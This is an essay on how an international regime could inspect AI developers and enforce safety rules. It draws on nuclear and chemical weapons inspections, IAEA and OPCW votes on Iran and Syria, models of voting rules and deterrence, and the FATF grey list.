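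Five days is long enough for an AI developer to remove evidence. An operator can stop a training run, move the model and delete the logs in an afternoon, whereas chemicals can leave traces that survive cleaning. An inspector who arrived later would need records that the operator couldn't alter.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments have not invoked challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. They would let some AI inspections start automatically, for example when monitors detect an unusual pattern of computing, so that no government would have to make the accusation. But governments would have to agree in advance to inspections they couldn't block, and data centres have many innocent reasons for a sudden change in workload. Governments might therefore set the threshold so high that no inspection would ever start automatically.

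The law that Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection of any American site on national security grounds, even when the convention gives inspectors the right to enter. Congress wrote this exception with chemical plants and military bases in mind, and it is unlikely to give inspectors more access to AI laboratories.

The convention's ordinary inspections are more encouraging. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, have visited private chemical plants thousands of times, including in the United States and China. But governments have declared these sites, and both sides know roughly what the inspectors will see.

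### Rivals that let each other in

The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-based missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At the factory gate, the Americans checked every truck large enough to carry the banned SS-20 missile. They did not need to enter the workshops where the factory made missiles that the treaty allowed.

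Argentina and Brazil had more to hide from each other. Under military rule, both ran secret uranium enrichment programmes, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Relations improved after civilians took over, and in 1987 and 1988 the two presidents invited each other to see their enrichment plants. The countries set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, only after that, in 1991. Each country's inspectors examine the other's plants. Most inspectors have regular jobs in nuclear organisations at home and join the agency for a mission. Each country fills half of the senior technical posts, and the top post alternates between the countries every year.

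This gives each country inspectors who know the technology and have good reason to be suspicious. It offers less assurance to other countries, since the two might agree to overlook each other's breaches. The IAEA therefore takes part under a four-way agreement, in force since 1994. The agency shares equipment and coordinates visits with the joint inspectorate but must reach its own conclusions.

Trade secrets have caused trouble even in nuclear inspections. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges at Resende, which it had hidden behind panels to protect the design. After months of argument, the inspectors accepted a compromise that let them see the pipes and valves around the machines. They needed to know how much uranium went in and came out, which they could check without knowing how the centrifuges worked.

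Euratom already had its own inspectors in the 1960s. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that this let Europeans inspect themselves, and it was especially worried about West Germany. Euratom's members did not want a second set of inspectors in their nuclear industries. Under a compromise they signed in 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA verified their findings, partly with its own measurements. A coalition of democracies that inspected only its own AI developers would invite the same complaint from China, and would probably need an outsider to check its work.

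These arrangements fit a broader pattern. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, which covers 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that the parties to two-state treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-state treaties. A likely reason is that mutual inspection becomes harder to organize as membership grows. Two states need only two sets of inspectors, but if twenty states all inspected one another, there would be 380 pairings of inspecting and inspected states.

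Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But all ten clauses that protected each side's satellites and other national surveillance from interference came from treaties between two states. The database suggests that if Washington and Beijing made a deal, American and Chinese officials would probably do the inspecting. It can't be used to estimate how likely a deal is, because it covers only treaties that governments concluded and leaves out failures such as the 1963 attempt at a comprehensive test ban.

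### Would AI meet the same conditions?

The Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile plant at Votkinsk because the United States let Soviet inspectors into one in Utah. Argentina and Brazil made a similar exchange with their nuclear facilities. The United States and China could do the same with their AI companies, but Britain has no leading laboratory to open in return. It can offer only skilled testers and goodwill, which may be why its access depends so much on the US government's current attitude. Most members of a universal body would have as little to offer as Britain, or less.

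Rivals have also tended to allow outside scrutiny once they no longer expected to win by refusing it. Argentina and Brazil had stopped treating each other as military threats before they exchanged inspectors. President Trump's refusal to allow such scrutiny while the United States leads suggests that Washington still expects to win by refusing. If a large lead in AI could become permanent, the leader has little reason to accept even monitoring that only warns of a rival's progress, according to the article in War on the Rocks.

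Computing power meets a further condition, that inspectors can answer their question without seeing much else. They can count chips, watch trucks and measure electricity from places a host might tolerate, much as at Votkinsk. The host can also cover sensitive parts of the computers with panels. But watching trucks won't reveal whether a trained model has left the site. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An inspector could therefore carry a model out, which was impossible with a missile at Votkinsk.

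Trade secrets are even harder to protect, because confidentiality rules can't make anyone forget them. An engineer who spends a week watching a rival train a model may come away with an idea that saves months of work.

Governments will probably let foreign inspectors count chips long before they let them handle models. Inspectors could still run safety tests before then if the model stayed on the developer's computers and they supplied the questions and saw only the answers. To show that the right model was tested, the developer could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from all the model's weights. The code would change if anyone altered a single weight, but nobody could use it to rebuild the model. Inspectors could later check that the model on sale has the same code. However, they would have to trust the machine that computes it, and a host country that didn't want foreign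 equipment near its models would insist on supplying that machine itself.

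## Can governments with opposed interests agree that a rule was broken?

Suppose inspectors get into a data centre and find records of a training run twice the agreed limit. The developer answers that these were two separate runs, each within the limit. The inspectors can report this answer along with the records, but governments will vote on whether to accept it. Some will be allies of the developer's home state, and others will be rivals.

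Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, found political controversy in every case of suspected non-compliance that the IAEA had handled. He thinks controversy is inevitable when governments with different interests and allegiances make the final judgement. Whether they reach a decision depends a good deal on how they vote.

### One board under four voting rules

Suppose inspectors report a breach to a board of 15 governments. Six want to condemn the accused, five will protect it whatever the evidence, and four are undecided.

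If the board decides by consensus, one protector can block any finding, so the board never condemns anyone. A simple majority is eight votes, so the six accusers must win over two of the four undecided members. A two-thirds majority is ten, so they need all four. Under reverse consensus, which the World Trade Organization uses for dispute rulings, a finding stands unless every member votes to reject it, so it always stands because the accusers won't vote against it.

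Inspectors make mistakes, though, and a rule that always upholds their findings also upholds the wrong ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 findings are correct. Suppose also that each undecided member decides independently, with a 70% chance of supporting a correct finding and a 30% chance of supporting a mistaken one.

| Voting rule | Undecided votes needed | Correct findings upheld, of 90 | Mistaken findings upheld, of 10 |
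|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Cannot pass | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 22 | Fewer than 1 |
| Simple majority | 2 | 82 | 3 |
| Reverse consensus | 0 | 90 | 10 |

A simple majority looks like a good compromise here only because the undecided members pay attention to the evidence. If they voted for other reasons, with a 50% chance either way, a majority would uphold about 62 correct findings and 7 mistaken ones.

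The figures also assume that nobody leaves. A government that can't block a finding may refuse to join, expel the inspectors or withdraw. In the earlier enforcement-chain example, inspectors had an 80% chance of getting access and the board had a 50% chance of agreeing on a breach. Reverse consensus would make the decision certain, but the whole gain would disappear if the chance of access fell to 40%. Under ordinary consensus, powerful states can join safely because nothing can happen to them without their agreement. This is presumably why the MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto each.

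Because reverse consensus lets inspectors' findings stand automatically, it also gives governments a strong reason to fight over who runs the secretariat and who becomes an inspector.

The IAEA counts only members "present and voting" when it calculates a majority, so abstentions are left out. Under that rule, the accusers on the invented board would win by six votes to five if all four undecided members abstained. An undecided government could therefore let the finding pass without voting to condemn a friendly government.

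### Iran's first referral

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Iran with inspectors in February 2003, and Iranian officials admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant. That June, ElBaradei gave the IAEA's board a report on Iran's "failures" to declare material and facilities in time.

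The United States wanted ElBaradei to declare Iran in non-compliance, which would trigger a report to the Security Council. He declined, arguing that the inspectors had not finished. According to Findlay, the secretariat never used the word about Iran in those years, although it was describing exactly that. Findlay approves of this restraint because inspectors keep a reputation for neutrality if they stick to what they measured, and governments have to take responsibility for the verdict.

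Many governments on the IAEA board had just watched the United States invade Iraq and feared that a finding against Iran would lead to another war. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, with Russia and China abstaining. It then delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council, and did so again in November, to give diplomacy another chance, according to the *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006).

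On 4 February 2006, three and a half years after the announcement in Washington, the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Russia and China voted in favour this time, after the other governments agreed that the Council would wait until March to take up the matter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Panel Puts Iran on Notice*. Egypt wanted a clause implying that Israel should give up its nuclear weapons. DW reported that the Americans accepted a vaguer call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Egypt voted yes. Neither concession concerned whether Iran had hidden an enrichment plant.

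Iran responded that it would stop cooperating with UN inspections and pursue full-scale enrichment, according to Dawn's *IAEA votes for taking Iran issue to UNSC* (2006). In practice, it ended the extra visits it had allowed voluntarily, while the basic inspections continued. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions, starting in December 2006.

The delay had some benefit. In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment while they negotiated, and it did so, on and off, into 2005. An automatic referral in 2003 might have prevented those talks. Findlay uses cases like this to argue that nobody can make the process automatic, because the board needs room to strike a bargain when the evidence is suspicious but not conclusive.

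### Sanctions that returned without a vote in favour

Under the deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015, it accepted tight limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran later broke the deal, so the negotiators turned the vote around. It worked like this:

1. Any government in the deal could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises.
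2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it passed nothing, the old sanctions returned.

A veto normally protects the accused, but under this rule, known as snapback, the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution in the second step. Russia and China could not vote to stop them. Snapback closely resembles reverse consensus, except that only a permanent member of the Council could be sure of getting its way alone.

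Britain, France and Germany started the process in late August 2025. Two drafts that would have extended the relief each received four of the nine votes needed, so no country had to use a veto. The sanctions came back on 27 September.

Several governments refused to accept the result. Russia and China argued that the Europeans had not followed the proper procedure, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. A year later both still denied the legitimacy of the committee meant to oversee the sanctions, and this effectively stopped its work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Something similar had happened in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members replied that it no longer had the right to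 do so and ignored the attempt.

Snapback therefore removed the vote on Iran's conduct, but governments then argued about whether anyone had properly started the procedure. Although snapback made the decision nearly certain, the penalty still depended on the same opposed governments.

### Iran's second referral

By 2025 the inspectors had spent six years asking Iran about uranium particles found at places it had never declared. They concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites that had been part of an organised programme until the early 2000s. They also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of the sites until 2018. They didn't know where it had gone, and they did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb.

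On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance, but it postponed deciding when to report to the Security Council (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote.

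Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The agency pulled out its inspectors by the end of the month, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext.

Inspectors regained some access in the autumn. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been attacked, as the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board demanded details of Iran's enriched uranium and of the bombed sites. According to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025), Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement. War broke out again on 28 February 2026.

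The board put off its duty to report Iran at five meetings in a row. The four governments behind the resolutions described this sequence in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) and argued that each delay had given Iran another chance but none had improved its cooperation. The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, compared with a little over four months for the same step in 2005 and 2006.

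The votes changed over the years like this. The November 2025 count comes from JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025), and the June 2026 count comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006: report to Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
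| June 2025: finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| November 2025: demand for information | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
| June 2026: finding repeated, still no report | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| September 2026: report to Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

Iran's supporters never came close to winning any of the five votes, and more than half of the board's 35 members voted against Iran each time. But if a resolution had needed two thirds of the whole board, or 24 votes, only the 2006 one would have passed. If it had needed two thirds of those voting yes or no, all five would have passed easily. About a third of the board abstained on the June 2025 finding, so under a two-thirds rule, the outcome would have depended on whether abstentions counted.

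### Where Iran's case stands in late 2026

The Security Council is unlikely to act on the September report, because Russia and China can veto any resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

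The inspectors know less than they did before the finding. In a report of 13 November they told members that they had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the strikes of June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where it is. The inspectors said they could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. That is different from concluding that it had, though politicians easily confuse the two. Iran has told the agency that inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

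Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says the bombing has made safe access "materially impossible". That is a good reason to keep inspectors out of a collapsed tunnel, but a weaker reason to withhold a written account of how much uranium survives and where. Iran may fear, though, that such an account would help an attacker plan the next strike.

Almost nobody disputes that inspectors have lost access in Iran. The referral's four Western sponsors, including the United States, treat this as a breach, while Russia and China treat it as the result of an illegal attack. More inspectors or better instruments would not settle that disagreement. The referral mostly concerned an older issue, uranium particles, on which Iran disputed the inspectors' evidence. Al-Monitor (2026) describes the standoff over the bombed sites as a separate dispute.

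### Syria and the way around a veto

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus killed more than 1,000 people and the United States threatened to bomb. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites to the OPCW and gave up its declared stocks, but chemical attacks continued. The OPCW's inspectors could establish that someone had used chlorine or sarin, but they had no authority to say who.

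In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint OPCW-UN investigation to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Assad's main ally, voted for it. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks. In October 2017 they blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal that month and twice more in November, so the investigation shut down.

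Russia's main complaint was that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. They had thought it too dangerous and relied instead on witnesses, images and samples that others had collected. They found that the sarin's chemistry matched that of Syria's old stocks. The lack of a visit was a real weakness, but ending the investigation did not fix it.

The accusers then took the matter to the OPCW's full membership, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW inspectors name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, passing the required two thirds of votes cast, or 71. Russia argued that the OPCW was usurping the Security Council's role.

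The new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in March 2017. That July the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. The resolution needed 28 votes, two thirds of all council members including abstainers, and got 29. Syria let the deadline pass. In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. No member had received that penalty before, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

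Four years had passed since the attacks, and losing a vote in The Hague did Assad very little harm. His government kept denying everything and obstructing the inspectors until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

Syria's new government let the OPCW in. The organisation now has a permanent presence there and can visit suspected sites and interview witnesses, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at sites that Assad had never declared, and it suspects that there are about 100 such sites. On 9 July the Executive Council gave Syria its rights back. Syria's state news agency reported that the decision was by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*).

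Governments that vote on an inspector's finding seldom learn afterwards whether it was right, but in Syria they did, at least in part. The inspectors' long-held suspicion that Assad was hiding weapons proved correct. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that a Syrian official told Reuters some of the munitions resembled those used in past attacks. This supports the conclusion about who carried out the attacks, although it can't prove who dropped a particular bomb.

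### What the two cases have in common

Russia protected the accused in both cases, at least after 2006, and lost nearly every vote in which it had no veto. Opposed interests therefore don't always prevent a finding that a rule was broken, but in these cases they delayed it by years and made the accusers weaken the response that followed.

The outcomes differ because the IAEA depends more on the Security Council than the OPCW does. The OPCW's members could impose a mild penalty themselves. The IAEA board referred its finding to the Council, where it went no further. The IAEA does have some penalties that don't require the Council. Under its statute, the board can cut off technical help, and the general conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds majority. The September 2026 resolution called for neither.

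Iran's two referrals, 20 years apart, also allow a rough comparison, since the same board referred the same country both times. The Security Council acted within months on the first, which Russia and China supported, but almost everyone expected it to do nothing about the second, which both opposed. The evidence against Iran had changed between the two, but relations between Russia and the West had changed much more. This suggests that, for a joint enforcer of AI rules, the attitude of the one or two governments able to block a penalty will matter more than the size of the majority.

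### If the strongest member is the home state

A case against an American frontier developer would differ from those against Iran and Syria, neither of which led the world in nuclear technology or supplied most of the board's members with something they needed. The nuclear record offers little direct help with such a case, because the treaty exempts the nuclear powers from the safeguards that Iran broke.

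Suppose the home state is one of the five protectors on the earlier board of 15, and two of the six accusers become undecided because they buy their chips and best AI models from that state. The board now has four accusers, five protectors and six undecided members. A majority requires four of the six undecided votes. If each undecided member has only a 50% chance of supporting a correct finding, because it also worries about its chip supply, the finding passes 34% of the time, compared with 92% before. A two-thirds rule would require all six votes, which happens less than 2% of the time. Abstentions now also favour the accused, because if all six undecided members abstain, the finding fails by four votes to five.

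Taking away the home state's vote when the board judges one of its companies would change nothing on this board. With 14 members left, a majority is still eight, and the accusers still need four of the undecided. The home state's power comes mainly from what the other members fear losing, not from its own vote. A secret ballot might help more, since the home state couldn't tell whom to punish. But when the IAEA voted on Iran behind closed doors, diplomats told reporters the count within hours.

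A board may also treat an ally's breach more leniently even when nobody has made threats. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, revealed that its scientists had secretly enriched milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. There were good reasons for leniency, since South Korea had come forward itself, cooperated, and produced so little. Still, American diplomats, who had been pressing for a finding against Iran, did not get one against South Korea.

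In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and who expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead the same way. Giving up the veto would have been a smaller sacrifice for the United States, which was the only nuclear power at the time and could count on most of the votes, than for a state that expected to be outvoted.

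Agreement may be easier when the accused is a company. The IAEA board could not condemn Iran's conduct without condemning its government, but a home state can disown a firm and might even want to. Washington, for example, did not shield Anthropic in June 2026, when it thought American security was at risk. If a breach frightens the home state as much as everyone else, it may accuse the company instead of protecting it. Agreement is harder when the breach mostly endangers other countries, or when the home state ordered or encouraged it.

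### Leaving less for the board to decide

Governments can also settle in advance what counts as a breach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), by a group of mostly independent researchers, draws on the IAEA and the OPCW to design a system for pausing large training runs. The researchers separate setting the rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, and point out that inspectors need a clear rule to measure against. "No training run above 10^25 operations" leaves a government protecting a developer less room for argument than "no unsafe models". It still leaves some, because a developer could split its training into two runs, each under the limit. And when the threshold went out of date, the board would have to vote on a new one.

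The plan includes chips that need a licence to keep working. Such licences could reverse the default, much as snapback did. If a licence ran out every six months and the board had to agree to renew it, a deadlock would stop the developer instead of protecting it. The main danger would then be wrongful shutdowns rather than wrongful findings, since a few hostile governments could refuse to renew a careful company's licence. Few home states would accept this unless renewal needed only a small number of votes, in which case their allies could supply those votes.

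### What would settle the matter

No board has yet had to decide whether a leading company from its most powerful member broke a safety rule. It would be very informative if a board found that one had, particularly if governments that rely on the company's home state voted for the finding, or if a board excused a clear breach.

Researchers could use old cases to test whether evidence counts for more than alliances when governments judge a violation. They could remove the countries' names from the IAEA's files on Iran, South Korea and the others, and ask experienced safeguards specialists which files describe non-compliance. If the specialists' answers matched the decisions of the IAEA's board, that would suggest evidence counted for more. But there are only about eight cases, and specialists might recognise most of them.

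Governments considering joining an AI inspectorate could run a similar test on themselves. Officials from each government would vote on the same invented inspection report, with an American developer in half the copies and a Chinese one in the other half. A large gap between the votes on the two versions would suggest bias, but a small gap would be weaker evidence of fairness, because officials in an exercise have no chip supplies at stake.

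## Will members impose penalties that cost them something?

A government may lose very little by voting to condemn a developer, but cutting that developer off from chips or customers means somebody loses business. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and parts it could no longer use. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government got a quarter of the revenue. The restriction was a security measure rather than a penalty for breaking a rule, but governments that cut off an offender's chips would feel the same pressure to resume sales.

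Members can also free-ride on each other's penalties, as countries do on emissions cuts. Suppose boycotting a developer would cost each of ten members $1 billion. Preventing the next breach is worth $10 billion to each member, and each member that joins the boycott makes prevention five percentage points more likely. Joining therefore brings a member an expected benefit of $0.5 billion for $1 billion, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would gain $5 billion for the same $1 billion.

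### Do agreements need penalties?

Some scholars think governments rarely need to punish each other. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states tend to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so they mostly want to keep them. Officials then follow the rules routinely, because reconsidering them each time takes effort and anyone who proposes an open violation must work hard to persuade colleagues. States that fall short have often misread a vague rule or lack the money and staff to carry it out. Clearer rules and practical help would improve their compliance more than sanctions, which Chayes and Chayes call "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy".

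They admit that nobody can measure how often states comply. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but left its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia alone, and there is no obvious way to score that record. They therefore treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption for treaty designers rather than a finding.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally complied with their agreements but thought this proved little. They imagined a school official who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost three quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, because they have switched to easier pieces. The official, who has counted only mistakes, concludes that rehearsals are useless. States may similarly keep their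 agreements because they sign ones that require little of them.

Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have without it. By that measure, many successful treaties were shallow. The American-Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s largely allowed what both sides already planned to build, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty required bigger changes, and American, Japanese and Italian shipbuilders all exceeded its limits.

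They also worked out how much punishment a deeper agreement needs. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5%. Even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the deal.

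The 1987 missile treaty, which put American inspectors at Votkinsk, fits poorly with their argument that deep agreements need strong enforcement, since it was deep and had no formal penalties. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so some of the cuts might have happened without the treaty. That reply is more convincing for the treaties of the early 1990s than for this one, which the superpowers signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up. Still, the general pattern supports them. Across a set of environmental agreements, depth and strength of enforcement have a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect).

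An AI agreement could be shallow or deep. An agreement to share incident reports would be shallow, and Chayes and Chayes are probably right about that kind, because a government with nobody who can interpret a report needs staff training more than a fine. A limit on training runs would be deep, because a developer would have to give up a model it was about to build while its competitors may be building theirs.

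The speed of AI development makes deep agreements harder still. Say that cheating brings a one-off gain *g*, and that the other side then withdraws cooperation worth *b* a year for *n* years. If each year counts *d* times as much as the year before, the threat deters cheating when

b × (d + d² + … + dⁿ) ≥ g

If the gain from cheating is three times the yearly benefit and *d* is 0.95, as in the tariff model, four years of punishment are enough to deter it. But a developer or government that expects the race to be over soon cares much less about later years. If its *d* is 0.6, even permanent punishment adds up to only 1.5 times the yearly benefit, half of what is needed. Threatening to end the agreement would not deter it. Members would need a penalty that takes effect quickly and takes away something besides the agreement's own benefits.

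### How countries grade each other on money laundering

Downs and colleagues suspected that the most effective penalties don't need every member to act together. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the model for Trager's certification plan, is the best example, because its members grade countries and banks then penalize those with poor grades.

Members grade each other in two ways, as The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains. They check a country's laws and institutions against 40 recommendations, and they rate how well its system works in practice as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes. In November 2025, assessors from six members and a regional body spent three weeks in Canada and interviewed roughly 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s AML Report Card* (2026).

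The full membership then discusses and adopts the report. Countries with good grades go into regular follow-up, while those with weaker grades go into enhanced follow-up and have to report back more intensively. If a country's grades are bad enough and it is slow to improve, it can end up on the grey list, a public list of countries that have serious gaps and have promised to close them. A separate blacklist consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in late 2026.

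Côte d'Ivoire went on the grey list in October 2024 and agreed to a plan for better supervision of banks and more prosecutions. In June 2026 the task force judged the plan substantially complete and authorised a visit to check, and in October it took the country off the list, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Neither membership nor an alliance with the United States protects a country from listing. Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025) records the removal of South Africa, which is a member. At least 18 American allies have been on the list, according to Zerden's *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse.

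A grey listing does not by itself require banks to run extra checks on every customer connected to the country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Banks often run those checks anyway, because their own governments punish them severely for handling dirty money. TD Bank, for example, paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions in time, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

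If an account in a listed country earns a bank $20,000 a year and the extra checks cost $30,000, the bank saves $10,000 by closing the account. It doesn't need to care about money laundering or wait for other banks to act, so the problem of the ten boycotters doesn't arise.

Morse calls this market enforcement, and her *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that it pushes governments to change their policies. A listed country can't ask the task force to withdraw its order to the banks, because the task force never gave one. Morse found that local banks in the Philippines and Thailand feared the higher costs and pressed their governments to pass the missing laws. Member governments also avoid the quarrels that sanctions would cause.

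### What a grey listing costs

The most cited estimate of the damage from gray-listing comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, 28 of which had been gray-listed. Listed countries tend to have other problems that deter investors, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of the listing from the effects of those problems. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select from 2,842 possible control variables, such as exchange rates and credit ratings, the ones that helped predict either capital flows or listings. They then estimated the effect of a listing with those variables held constant.

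After a country was grey-listed, its capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank and other lending all fell. The baseline estimate covers the three quarters on either side of the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, the fall was 4.8%. The narrower window may miss investors who left early or late, but the wider one may include the effects of other bad news. Grey listings made up only 0.7% of the observations, so the average is based on little data.

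*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a later study for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, that is about $325 million to $650 million a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion on Kida and Paetzold's figure. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A penalty that continues after the offence has ended is unfair and gives listed countries less reason to reform.

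Even the smaller effect is in some doubt. Morse found that cross-border bank funding fell by about 15%, but the analysis was based on ten listed countries. When other researchers repeated it with 47, they found a fall of only 2% or 3%, which they could not distinguish from chance. Banks consult dozens of other lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers, so they may learn little from one more list. Governments still seem to fear the grey list, and they change their laws to stay off it. A penalty can deter as long as people believe it will do harm, but they might stop believing that if a few countries were listed and suffered little.

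Nobody has shown that the grey list reduces money laundering, either. Laws have improved much faster than results. The task force's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had the lowest rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

### The lowest grade for the most powerful member

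The United States received the lowest grade for company ownership transparency in both 2016 and 2026. American states generally don't ask who really owns a company, so criminals can use companies to hide money.

The United States responded slowly to its first bad grade. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies began telling the Treasury who owned them in 2024. The Treasury had received about 15 million reports on American companies by March 2025, when it exempted those companies. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and plans to delete the information it has collected on Americans (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*). The assessors estimated that the rules now cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies the government originally meant to cover (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation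 2026*).

The new evaluation, published on 1 December 2026, calls the American system "mature and highly capable" and rates it high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes. It gives the lowest rating to ownership transparency and to the supervision of lawyers, estate agents and others outside finance. The task force put the United States in enhanced follow-up, with three years to fix the worst gaps. Before publication, the Treasury had announced in a press release that the task force recognised the system's effectiveness.

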